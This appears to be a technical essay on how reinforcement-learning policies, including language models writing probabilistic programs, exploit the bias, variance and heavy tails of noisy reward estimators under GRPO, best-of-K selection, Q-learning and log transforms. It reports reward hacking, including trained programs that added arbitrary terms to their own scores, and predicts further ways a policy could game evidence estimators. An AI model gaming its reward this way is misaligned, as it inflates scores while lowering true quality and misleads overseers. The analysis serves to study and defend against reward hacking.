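# When policies learn to exploit the bias and variance of stochastic reward estimators

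## Rewards that are estimates: the background

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system, called the policy, by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. An output's score is its reward. Given an input, the policy produces outputs at random, some with higher probability than others. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, describes the simplest arrangement for a language model, in which the policy receives one prompt, writes one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and receives one reward, and then the episode ends.

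Designers often cannot compute the reward they want to increase. It may be an average over infinitely many values of an unknown quantity, or the verdict of experts whose time is expensive. The training code then uses a reward estimator, a random procedure that can return different numbers for the same output. A statistician who uses such an estimator once, on a model chosen beforehand, can report an error bar. But a training run uses it many thousands of times, on outputs that the policy itself produces, and after each batch shifts the policy towards outputs that scored well. If the estimator's errors are larger, or tend to be positive, on some kinds of output, training can raise the estimate without raising the true reward.

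### How a reward changes a policy

Suppose the policy has adjustable parameters θ and produces output y with probability π(y). Let R(y) be the true reward. The designers want to raise J(θ) = E[R(y)], the average reward over the policy's outputs. They usually cannot differentiate R itself; a count of passed software tests, for instance, has no useful derivative. Policy-gradient methods differentiate the probabilities instead. Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

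∇J(θ) = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)].

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so sampling can estimate it. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams published in 1992, draws a batch of outputs, scores each one, and changes θ to make each output more likely in proportion to its score.

The sampled gradient is noisy, so practitioners commonly subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the output, from the reward. This does not change the average gradient, because the probabilities sum to one and E[∇log π(y)] is therefore zero. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight, and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. The policy update then depends on how each answer scored relative to the others in its group.

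Many training runs also hold the policy near a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They do so with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write for two distributions P and Q as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two agree and grows as P puts more probability on outcomes that Q makes unlikely. It is measured in nats, which are units of natural-log probability, so one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a hundred, its divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets how strongly moving away from the reference policy is penalised.

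### Reward hacking

A boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of following the course is a stock example of reward hacking: a policy does well on the reward in use and badly on the one its designers meant. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

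J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room earns one unit of true reward. A substitute reward, or proxy, that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. But a proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic (true reward one) above cleaning both other rooms (true reward two).

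The main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes every small adjustment of some policy's action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy avoids all conflict with a true reward that distinguishes between policies only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and when two linear functions point in different directions, some step always raises one and lowers the other. For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that some informative and conflict-free proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates that theorem with the added condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, because on a line a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal.

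The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A pair of rewards counts as hackable even if training would never reach the policies on which they conflict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy.

Skalse and colleagues allow a reward to be random but compare policies by expected reward, which averages out the randomness. A very noisy estimator therefore counts as a perfect proxy if its average equals the true reward on every output, even though training uses single runs of the estimator rather than that average.

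### Bias, variance and tails, output by output

A stochastic estimator can give a different result R̂(y) each time it is run on the same output y. Its bias is b(y) = E[R̂(y)] − R(y), the average estimate minus the true reward. Its variance is the spread of R̂(y) around that average. Relative variance is the variance divided by the square of the quantity estimated, so it has no units. A relative variance of 0.01 means a typical error of 10 per cent. Relative variance suits rewards that are logarithms, because a relative error of 3 per cent in a quantity changes its logarithm by about 0.03 nats.

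A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues define this as e^(tx) times the probability of exceeding x growing without limit as x increases, for every positive t. A distribution whose tail shrinks like 1/x² is heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is not. When two independent heavy-tailed errors have a large sum, the most likely cause is one enormous error rather than two fairly big ones, so a single run can largely determine a batch average.

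All of these are properties of the estimator on one output, and they can differ between outputs. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise define a proxy gap for each prompt and output as the true objective minus the proxy reward, which is the bias with its sign reversed. They find such gaps in reward models fitted to human preferences, in AI judges and in automatic verifiers of mathematics and code. A stochastic estimator adds a spread around the gap, which can also vary between outputs.

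How a reward estimator's bias varies across outputs matters more than its average level. A bias of +3 on every output doesn't change the average gradient, because it acts like a baseline, but a bias of +3 on long answers and zero on short ones rewards the policy for writing longer answers.

### Evidence as a reward

Consider a policy that writes statistical models. Each output is a probabilistic program, code that specifies how some unknown quantities arise at random and how the data follow from them. Such a policy should earn more for models that predict the data well, and the standard measure of that is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood. Gronau, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling*, define it as the likelihood averaged over the prior:

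Z = ∫ p(data | u) p(u) du.

Here u stands for the unknown quantities, the prior p(u) is the model's probability distribution over them before any data arrive, and the likelihood p(data | u) is the probability of the data given u. A model that spreads its probability over many possible data sets assigns less to the one that occurred, which lowers its evidence without any separate penalty for complexity.

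*Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact argument for using log evidence as a reward. Suppose data sets are drawn from a true distribution H, and a program assigns them probabilities q. The program's average log evidence equals a constant that doesn't depend on the program, minus KL(H‖q), so raising the average is equivalent to bringing q closer to H. This holds only if q is a probability distribution. A program whose probabilities over possible data don't sum to one can report any score, which is called likelihood hacking.

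Several recent systems score models this way. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) uses a language model to propose programs and computes their marginal likelihood with sequential Monte Carlo, a method that moves a population of guesses from the prior towards the values the data support. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) searches for program structures with high marginal likelihood and, where that is intractable, uses an evidence lower bound (ELBO), whose exact value never exceeds the log evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists computing marginal likelihoods to test a model's structure among the tasks of an automated scientist. Karwowski and colleagues used log evidence as a training reward. They trained a four-billion-parameter language model with GRPO to write programs, and estimated the reward using sequential Monte Carlo with 500 guesses.

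### The three-toss example

Their task was a very small statistical problem about a coin with an unknown chance of heads, tossed three times. It is also a good test case for reward estimators because every quantity has an exact value.

Say the tosses give one head in a stated order: tail, head, tail. The program treats the chance of heads p as uniform between 0 and 1. The likelihood is p(1 − p)², and the evidence is

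Z = ∫ p(1 − p)² dp = 1/12 ≈ 0.0833,

or −2.485 in natural logs. A result in Gronau and colleagues confirms it. Under a uniform prior every possible number of heads in n tosses has probability 1/(n + 1), so one head in three tosses has probability 1/4, which three equally likely orders share.

A program that models the coin as fair gives these data probability 1/8, or −2.079 in logs, and scores higher than the uniform program. The ranking can change with the data. If the chance of heads is uniformly distributed, as in the experiment of Karwowski and colleagues, the uniform program's log evidence averages −1.936 over all data sets, against −2.079 for the fair-coin program. The difference of 0.144 nats is the KL divergence of the fair-coin program from the true distribution. From here on, the data stay fixed at tail, head, tail, and a program's true reward is its evidence for them, or the logarithm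 of that evidence.

If we couldn't do the integral, the simplest way to estimate it would be to draw values of p from the prior and average the likelihood across them. Gronau and colleagues demonstrate this on a longer series, two correct answers to ten questions. With twelve draws from the uniform prior, they get 0.0945, where the exact value is 0.0909. Averaging p(1 − p)² over the same draws gives 0.0799, 4 per cent below the exact value of 0.0833.

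That was slightly lucky. The average squared likelihood is ∫ p²(1 − p)⁴ dp = 1/105, so the relative variance of a single draw is

(1/105) / (1/12)² − 1 = 144/105 − 1 ≈ 0.371.

Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N. Twelve draws leave a typical error of about 18 per cent, and 500 draws leave 2.7 per cent. The estimate of Z is unbiased for any number of draws.

The relative variance of 0.371 per draw is specific to one program and one data set. For the same program, it rises to 2.39 with ten heads in thirty tosses and to about 9.4 with a hundred heads in three hundred. More data narrow the range of p with appreciable likelihood, so fewer prior draws land inside it. *Bayes factors for accelerated life testing models* (2021) warns of the same effect with flat priors, where a few large likelihood values dominate the estimate.

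The policy can also change the variance when the data are fixed. For example, a program could give probability 9/16 to a coin with p = 1/3 and probability 7/16 to a two-headed coin, which could never have produced these tosses. Its evidence is again exactly 1/12, but its relative variance is 0.778, about twice that of the uniform program. A program that fixes p at 0.104 also has evidence of almost exactly 1/12, but has zero variance. An exact reward would be almost the same for all three programs.

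### Two routes to exploitation

One way a policy can exploit the estimator is by changing the average of the estimate. When the reward is the logarithm of a single-draw estimate, the uniform program's reward averages −3, which is 0.515 nats below the true −2.485, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equally large overestimate raises it. A program that fixes p has no such bias because it draws nothing. Fixing p at 0.07 is a poor guess, with log evidence of −2.80, but it still outscores the uniform program on average. Training that moves the policy from the uniform program to this one raises the estimated reward by 0.20 nats and lowers the true reward by 0.32 nats. The estimate and the true reward are therefore hackable in the sense used by Skalse and colleagues.

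The policy gradient contains this error explicitly. If the estimate has bias b(y), the average gradient becomes

E[R̂(y) ∇log π(y)] = ∇E[R(y)] + ∇E[b(y)],

and the second term pushes the policy towards outputs with a more favourable bias. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved that averaging over more sampled outputs cannot remove such a term. A better estimate of each output can: with 500 draws inside the logarithm, the uniform program's bias shrinks to about 0.0004 nats. The same work shows that reward noise with zero mean leaves the gradient unbiased and adds at most some variance, which falls as the batch grows.

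That guarantee covers the average gradient from fresh runs of the estimator. It does not cover selection, which is any step that keeps some outputs, policies or checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) because their estimated reward was high. Selection can favor lucky draws even when the estimator is unbiased. If we score a hundred identical copies of the uniform program with one draw each, this time without the logarithm, and keep the highest, its score will almost certainly be above 0.14, although its evidence is 0.0833, the same as every other copy's. The overshoot is the amount by which a selected output's estimate exceeds its true reward.

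Because overshoot grows with the spread of the estimates, selection also rewards the policy for writing noisier programs. If the estimator is run twice on each program, with one draw per run, and the better score is kept, the program with the two-headed coin averages 0.120. The program that fixes p at 0.104 averages 0.083, even though both programs have the same evidence.

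## Find out how the optimiser selects

Whether an estimator's noise does harm depends on how the training code uses each estimate. For example, a policy might choose between two outputs. Output A has a true reward of 1, and the estimator always returns 1. Output B has a true reward of 0, and the estimator returns a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimator is unbiased on both. Some common training rules move the policy towards A, which has the higher true reward, but others move it towards B.

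### Averaging the estimates

Plain policy-gradient training moves towards A. Write the estimate as R(y) + η, where the error η averages zero on every output y. The error adds η ∇log π(y) to the sampled gradient. For a given y the second factor is fixed and the first averages zero, so the product averages zero as well. This is true however large the errors are, and however much their spread differs between outputs. The errors do add variance. With K independently scored outputs in the batch, the addition is

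E[σ²(y) ‖∇log π(y)‖²] / K,

where σ²(y) is the estimator's variance on y.

Timor and colleagues prove the corresponding result for episodes of H steps. If the reward at every step has independent noise of variance σ², and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the added variance is at most σ²HW²/(K(1 − γ)²). Here W² is the largest squared gradient of log π in an episode, averaged over episodes. Their theorem assumes the same noise variance everywhere, which won't hold for an estimator of evidence. A cap on the variance is enough for the variance bound, and unbiasedness requires neither assumption.

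In the example, suppose one parameter θ sets the log-odds of writing B, and the policy currently writes each output half the time. The true gradient is −0.25, so following it lowers the probability of B. A gradient estimated from K sampled outputs has mean −0.25 and variance 0.1875/K, and two thirds of that variance comes from the noise in B's score. With 100 outputs the standard error is 0.043, so the estimated gradient almost always points towards A.

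If B's estimates have a bias of 1.5 and nothing else changes, the average gradient becomes +0.125 and training moves towards B. Using a batch of a million outputs would only measure the wrong direction more precisely. Timor and colleagues prove their results on noise and bias but don't test them experimentally. Their experiments test a bound on how model errors change returns and a rule for dividing data between two learned models.

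GRPO's group-mean baseline includes each answer's own reward, which biases the gradient, as Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. For plain average reward this bias is harmless because it only multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/G for a group of G answers, or 7/8 for a group of eight, and leaves the direction unchanged.

Averaging also affects how much compute to use on each estimate. Timor and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed amount of reward compute between accurate estimates of a few outputs and rough estimates of many. Their bound depends only on the product of an estimate's compute and its variance. For an average of independent Monte Carlo draws, doubling the draws doubles the compute and halves the variance, so the product is constant and the bound favours neither option. If some of the noise is irreducible,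 the bound favours the estimates that use the least compute. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to generate the outputs, which may well be larger for a language model. It also applies only to training on the average gradient. Under the rules described below, a policy can exploit noisy estimates that use little compute.

### Keeping the highest scores

Suppose instead that the code scores a batch of twenty outputs once each, ten of each kind, and trains the policy to imitate the highest scorer. Every copy of A scores 1. A single draw from B stays below 1 with probability 0.841, so the probability that at least one of the ten copies of B beats A is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If the policy then writes B four times in five, the next batch of twenty contains about sixteen copies of B, and the chance that one wins rises to 94 per cent. As training continues, the true reward falls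 towards zero while the winning score rises.

| Draws of B | Average of the highest draw | Chance that it beats A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 16% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | over 99.9% |

The highest draw grows slowly with the number of draws because the errors are normal; heavy-tailed errors can make it grow much faster.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect for business decisions. The result does not assume normality. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the truly best option, or it would not have won. If estimates are unbiased, the best option's estimate equals its true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as the winner's. So on average the winner's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

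The size of the effect depends on how close the options are in true value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives figures for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of one. When the options are equally good, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22, from a faulty simulation), and the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07. A policy late in training is likely to be near the high end of this range, since it mostly writes outputs of similar quality.

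*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, measures the curse by comparing the winning estimate with either the value of the truly best option or the winner's own true value. The distinction matters here too. In the first batch of twenty, the winning score averages 1.59, which is 0.59 above the value of A, the best option, but 1.41 above the true value of whichever output won. Overshoot is the second gap, which is the relevant one for a policy that will go on to imitate the winner.

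Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for overshoot when the options differ in quality. If the true values of K candidates have standard deviation s and the errors have standard deviation e, both normal, the winner's overshoot averages

κ e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws. With sixteen candidates κ is 1.77, and if s and e are both 1 the overshoot is 1.25. Halving e reduces it to 0.40. A more accurate estimator therefore helps twice, by making each error smaller and by making it less likely that an error decides the winner.

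They also measured the overshoot in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the code kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of test questions. Accuracy on 600 other questions stood in for the true reward. In pre-registered runs that selected on 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on the other 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the score in the 16-question runs rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the other 600 questions fell by 0.6 points, a change within the margin of error.

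The evidence that noisy selection also lowers true reward is weaker. On TREC, a question-classification task, the smaller of two models gained 24.2 points with 256 questions and 13.7 with 16. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the larger set made no clear difference. Accuracy got worse in an early run, but this did not replicate. Stricter rules for accepting a new instruction, including a Bayesian threshold, did no better over whole runs than keeping the highest scorer.

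These loops used the same questions in every round, so an instruction that scored well by luck kept its advantage. An estimator with a fixed random seed has the same defect. Its error on a given output never changes, so it acts as a bias, and even an optimiser that uses plain averaging will exploit it. Rescoring the winner with fresh randomness exposes chance errors but not recurring ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example of a recurring error. A model of the wrong shape, fitted to randomly assigned treatments between 0 and 1, recommends treatment 1 and predicts an outcome of at least half the maximum, when the real outcome is zero. Splitting the data in half does not help, because the model is wrong in the same way on both halves.

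### Taking a maximum inside the learning rule

Q-learning, a method for tasks with many steps, makes a selection at every update. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After the action leads to a reward r and a new state s′, the method moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Since the values of Q are noisy, their maximum is too high on average. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, identify this as the optimizer's curse.

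Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the overestimate. If n actions are equally good and the errors are uniform between −ε and ε, each update overestimates by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.06. Later updates copy the error back to earlier states. If every state has the same excess, it settles at 0.06/(1 − γ), or 0.6. In a simulated robot task where the largest final reward was 1, one of their function approximators often learned values that were too high by 10 or more. The overestimate disappears when one action is so much better than the others that the range of its estimates does not overlap with theirs.

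More data reduces the overestimate slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that, for a simple task with k actions and normally distributed rewards of standard deviation σ, the overestimate after n episodes is at least of order σ√(k log k)/√n. This is about what the table above would lead one to expect. Each action gets roughly n/k episodes, so its estimate has an error of about σ√(k/n), and taking the highest of k such estimates multiplies the error by roughly √(log k).

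In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) tested whether taking the maximum over noisy value estimates causes overestimation. They added zero-mean normal noise to the value estimates in a small task. Q-learning, which uses the maximum, settled on values that were too high. The same noise barely affected SARSA-style learning, which replaces the maximum with an average over the policy's own choices, but this method learned more slowly. They therefore proposed starting close to the maximum and moving gradually to the average. Across ten simulated movement tasks, this raised the mean scores of two standard algorithms, TD3 from 493 to 740 and SAC from 658 to 746.

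Another remedy still picks the action with the highest estimate, but evaluates it separately. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposes learning two value functions, using one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each is estimated with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The higher of the two estimates averages 1.20, above the better action's true value of 1. If a second, independent set of estimates supplies the value of the chosen action, the average is 0.76, because the first set picks the better action only 76 per cent of the time. This estimate is unbiased for the chosen action's value, but too low for the best action's.

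The remedy works to the extent that the two sets of errors are independent. Double DQN, a widely used version for neural networks, takes an older copy of the same network as its second estimator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Double DQN cut overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 Atari games. But the old copy shares many of the network's errors, so some overestimation remains. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two value functions on different batches of data and had each function learn from the other. Their method overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed it on 47 of 57 Atari games.

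A more pessimistic remedy, common in robot control, trains two value functions (critics) and uses the lower of their two estimates. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, the lower estimate averages 0.56 standard deviations below the true value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends this by arguing that underestimation usually just slows learning, while overestimation can drive the policy towards actions that only appear valuable. That seems right as a default, but noise still affects which actions the optimiser selects. An action worth 1.5, with critic errors of standard deviation 1, gets an average score of 0.94, which ranks it below an action worth 1 that the critics estimate without error. Underestimates also spread backwards from state to state, as overestimates do. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) describes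 several algorithms designed largely to counteract underestimation, and adds another, which pairs pessimistic estimates with two policies that explore optimistically.

### Rewarding the best of K attempts

Some training objectives include the maximum on purpose. Users of a reasoning model often sample several answers and need only one to be right, so designers may train for the highest reward among K answers instead of the average. Takashiro and colleagues study this objective, called max@K. In one form of its gradient, an answer with reward r receives credit

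max(0, r − W),

where W is the highest reward among the other K − 1 answers. An answer that does not beat the others gets nothing, and falling far short costs no more than falling just short. Upward errors therefore earn credit that downward errors do not take away.

Averaged over W, the credit is a convex function of r, and its second derivative is the probability density of W at r. When the noise is small, a variance of σ² therefore adds about σ²/2 times that density to the average credit. The increase is largest for answers whose true reward is close to the best of their competitors.

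Suppose the policy nearly always writes output A, and K is 2. Another copy of A ties with its competitor and earns nothing. Output B earns 0.083 on average because its noisy score sometimes exceeds 1, so training makes B more common. The policy that maximises the objective writes B about 14 per cent of the time. With K = 10, it writes B about 98 per cent of the time, and its average true reward is 0.02.

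If rewards are exact, designers may want a wide spread of scores under this objective, because a policy whose answers vary in quality gives a better best answer. Takashiro and colleagues trained on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Their method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 2.4 and 5.2 per cent on two models, compared with an earlier max@K method. But when the spread comes from the estimator's noise, users receive an answer that scored highest by chance. A better baseline won't fix this. The baseline Takashiro and colleagues used cut the variance of the gradient by 77 per cent on one of the models, but it is designed to leave the average gradient unchanged, and that average includes the reward for noise.

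### Logarithms, limits and standard deviations

Even a rule that only averages can become exploitable if the code transforms the estimate first. The usual transformation for evidence is the logarithm. Suppose the estimate is Z(1 + δ), where the relative error δ has mean zero and variance v. Then

log(Z(1 + δ)) = log Z + δ − δ²/2 + …,

and the average is about log Z − v/2. The variance has turned into a bias, and a policy can raise its reward by writing programs whose evidence is easier to estimate.

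In the three-toss example, the uniform program has a relative variance of 0.371 per draw. With twelve draws, v is 0.031, so the log estimate is about 0.015 nats too low. The approximation is accurate only when v is small. For a single draw it gives a bias of −0.19, but the actual bias is −0.515. It fails when the estimate can be zero. The program with the two-headed coin has a 7 in 16 chance of a zero likelihood on each draw, and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of twelve zeros in a row, which makes the reward minus infinity.

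More draws help only if the code averages them before taking the logarithm. If it takes the logarithm of each draw first and then averages, the full −0.515 remains no matter how many draws there are.

Other transformations follow the same rule. Applying a smooth function g to an unbiased estimate with mean μ and variance σ² adds a bias of about g″(μ)σ²/2. Functions that bend downwards, such as logarithms and square roots, therefore penalise variance, while those that bend upwards, such as squares and exponentials, reward it. Similarly, a lower limit on the reward favours variance near that limit, and an upper limit penalises it. For example, if the code replaces negative scores with zero, B's average score rises from 0 to 0.40. If B's errors had a standard deviation of 3, the average would rise to 1.20, and plain policy-gradient training would prefer B to A.

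Many implementations of GRPO also divide each answer's reward, after subtracting the group mean, by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The result is the answer's advantage, the number that multiplies its gradient. An answer's error affects both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so the advantage can be biased even if the reward is not. Let s be the standard deviation of the true rewards in a group of G answers, let answer i lie a standard deviations from the group mean, and let its error have variance σᵢ². A second-order expansion gives an average advantage of about

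a (c − σᵢ²/(G s²)) + d,

where c and d are the same for every answer in the group. Noise lowers the average advantage of a good answer and raises that of a bad one, so a policy gets less blame for a bad answer if its score is erratic. With eight answers and an error half as large as s, this term is only about 3 per cent of the advantage. Noise also inflates the measured standard deviation, which reduces c, so prompts with noisy rewards have less influence on training than prompts with precise ones.

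Large, lopsided errors can do much more damage. For example, a group might contain seven copies of A and one copy of a third output, C, whose true reward is 0. The estimator gives C a score of 1.5 with probability 0.6 and −2.25 with probability 0.4, which averages to zero. If the code only subtracts the group mean, C's average advantage is −0.875, and training makes it rarer. But because seven of the eight rewards are identical, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives C an advantage of +2.65 whenever it scores above 1 and −2.65 whenever it scores below 1, however far below. C's average advantage is then +0.53, so training makes it more common, even though the estimator is unbiased and every copy of A is better.

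## Know how each estimator of evidence fails

Selection and non-linear transformations turn an estimator's random errors into reward, so the size and direction of those errors matter. For estimators of the evidence, Z, both depend largely on where the draws come from. Estimators that start from the prior usually average to exactly Z, but in hard problems most single runs are too low. Estimators that use draws from the posterior, the distribution of the unknown quantities given the data, often average to 1/Z, and inverting them gives an estimate of Z that is too high in most runs.

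A policy that writes the model can enlarge these errors, because the model determines the posterior. We don't yet know whether training would find ways to do this. In the training runs of Karwowski and colleagues, every program that scored above +3 nats added arbitrary terms to its own score, which is not an estimation error. They mention attacks on a failing inference algorithm only as a future possibility. The exploits described below are therefore predictions from the mathematics.

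### Draws from the prior or from a proposal

Averaging the likelihood L(u) over prior draws, as for the three tosses above, gives an unbiased estimate of Z. In *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020) write the evidence as the highest likelihood multiplied by an "Occam factor" between 0 and 1, which shrinks as the prior becomes vaguer. An average of likelihoods cannot exceed the highest likelihood, so the estimate can be at most Z divided by the Occam factor, and a vaguer prior allows a larger overestimate. In the three-toss example, the highest likelihood is 4/27, at p = 1/3, and the Occam factor is 0.5625, so no run can overstate the log evidence by more than 0.575 nats.

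The variance is finite whenever the likelihood has a maximum, as it always does for coin tosses. For continuous measurements, the likelihood is a density and may have no maximum. Suppose a program fixes the mean of a normal distribution at the one observed measurement and draws the standard deviation σ from the density 2σ between 0 and 1. The evidence is 0.80, but the likelihood grows like 1/σ as σ shrinks, so its average square is infinite, and so is the variance.

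Importance sampling draws instead from a proposal distribution q and averages the importance weights

w(u) = L(u) × prior(u) / q(u).

This is unbiased for Z if q covers every value that the posterior allows. The variance is infinite if q becomes small too quickly where the posterior does not. In the three-toss example the posterior density is 12p(1 − p)², with mean 0.4. The proposal 504p³(1 − p)⁵ has the same mean and is somewhat narrower, which looks harmless. But the average squared weight is

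(1/504) ∫ dp / (p(1 − p)),

which diverges at both ends. About one draw in 700 has a weight more than ten times the evidence.

If the inference code uses a fixed proposal, a policy could produce such weights by writing models whose posteriors are wider than the proposal. The policy would benefit from this only under a rule that keeps the highest scores.

### How many draws importance sampling needs

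The relative variance of a single weight equals the chi-squared divergence of the posterior from the proposal, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives that the number of draws required is about equal to this divergence when it is finite, and about the exponential of the KL divergence when it is infinite.

The KL divergence describes a typical run better. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the estimate is accurate with high probability once the number of draws is well above

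exp(KL(posterior‖proposal)),

and usually too low when the number is well below it. "Well above" means by more than the typical spread of the log of the density ratio. In one of their examples, the target is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and the proposal is the same number for a fair coin. Their formula gives about 3,700 draws, whereas a calculation from the variance asks for 2.8 million.

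For the three tosses, the KL divergence of the posterior from the uniform prior is 0.235, and from the narrower proposal it is 0.179. By this measure the narrower proposal is slightly better, even though it gives infinite variance. A typical run is accurate with either proposal, as the small KL divergences suggest. But a rule that picks the best of thousands of runs depends on the rare large weights, which the variance reflects. The variance and the tails therefore matter more than the KL divergence when training on the highest scores.

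The number of draws the prior average needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For one coin with a hundred heads in three hundred tosses, the posterior diverges from the uniform prior by 2.19 nats, so about nine draws are enough. For a program with twenty such coins, each with its own tosses, the divergences add up to 43.8 nats, and the prior average needs about 10¹⁹ draws. With 500 draws, the estimate will almost always be far too low. A policy rewarded for the logarithm of this estimate would have a much stronger incentive to fix uncertain parameters at guessed values than it had in the example with three tosses.

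*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) settles what happens near the threshold by proving that the ratio of estimate to truth converges to 1 if and only if the density ratio at a typical draw from the target becomes negligible compared with the number of draws. The proof is for rare-event probabilities, but it needs only a density ratio that averages to one, so it also applies to evidence. In the twenty-coin program, the log of the density ratio has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the requirement of 10¹⁹ draws is uncertain by a factor of about 24 in either direction.

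Practitioners often judge convergence by estimating the variance from the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this can fail badly, because the estimated variance is also small when a run has missed the large weights. They propose checking instead that the largest weight's average share of the total is below a threshold such as 0.01. They also give a case where their own test fails, in which half of the target's probability is on one of N values and the proposal is uniform over all N. Until a draw hits that value, all the weights are equal and the estimate is half the correct value.

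A policy could write a program like this. With N = 100,000 and 500 draws, one run in 200 hits the hidden value and gives an estimate about 100 times the true evidence. In a batch of 800 such programs, the size Karwowski and colleagues used, about four would hit it. Averaging the logarithms would penalize the program, since the other runs are 0.69 nats too low, but keeping the top scorer would reward it.

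Luo, Beatson and colleagues (2020) point out in *SUMO* that an optimiser can always choose parameters that make the downward bias of the log estimate arbitrarily large. A policy that minimises the score has a reason to do this, unlike one that maximises it.

### The harmonic mean

Newton and Raftery proposed the harmonic mean estimator in 1994. It needs only the likelihoods of posterior draws, which a statistician who has fitted the model already has. By Bayes' theorem the posterior density is L(u) × prior(u) / Z, so the posterior average of 1/L(u) is

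∫ prior(u) / Z du = 1/Z.

The estimator averages 1/L over the posterior draws and inverts the result.

For the three tosses, 1/L is 1/(p(1 − p)²) and the posterior density is 12p(1 − p)². Their product is 12 for every p, so the average is 12, as it should be. The average square is

12 ∫ dp / (p(1 − p)²),

which is infinite, mainly because of values of p near 1. In general the variance is infinite whenever the prior average of 1/L is.

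Because the product is constant, each interval of p contributes to the average in proportion to its width. Values above 0.95 contribute a twentieth of the total, but only about one posterior draw in 2,080 lands there. A run of 500 draws misses this range 79 per cent of the time, so its average of 1/L is usually below 12 and its estimate of the evidence is too high. When a draw lands there, the error goes the other way. A single draw at p = 0.97 has a reciprocal likelihood of about 1,146, which adds 2.3 to the average of 500.

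Longer runs do not make the errors symmetric. A single draw overstates the evidence 81 per cent of the time, and with more draws that probability tends to two thirds. The estimate is too high whenever the average of 1/L falls below its mean, and the average stays skewed that way because the probability that 1/L exceeds x falls only like 4x^(−3/2). The same tail makes the typical error shrink with the cube root of the number of draws instead of the square root, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes a thousand times as many draws.

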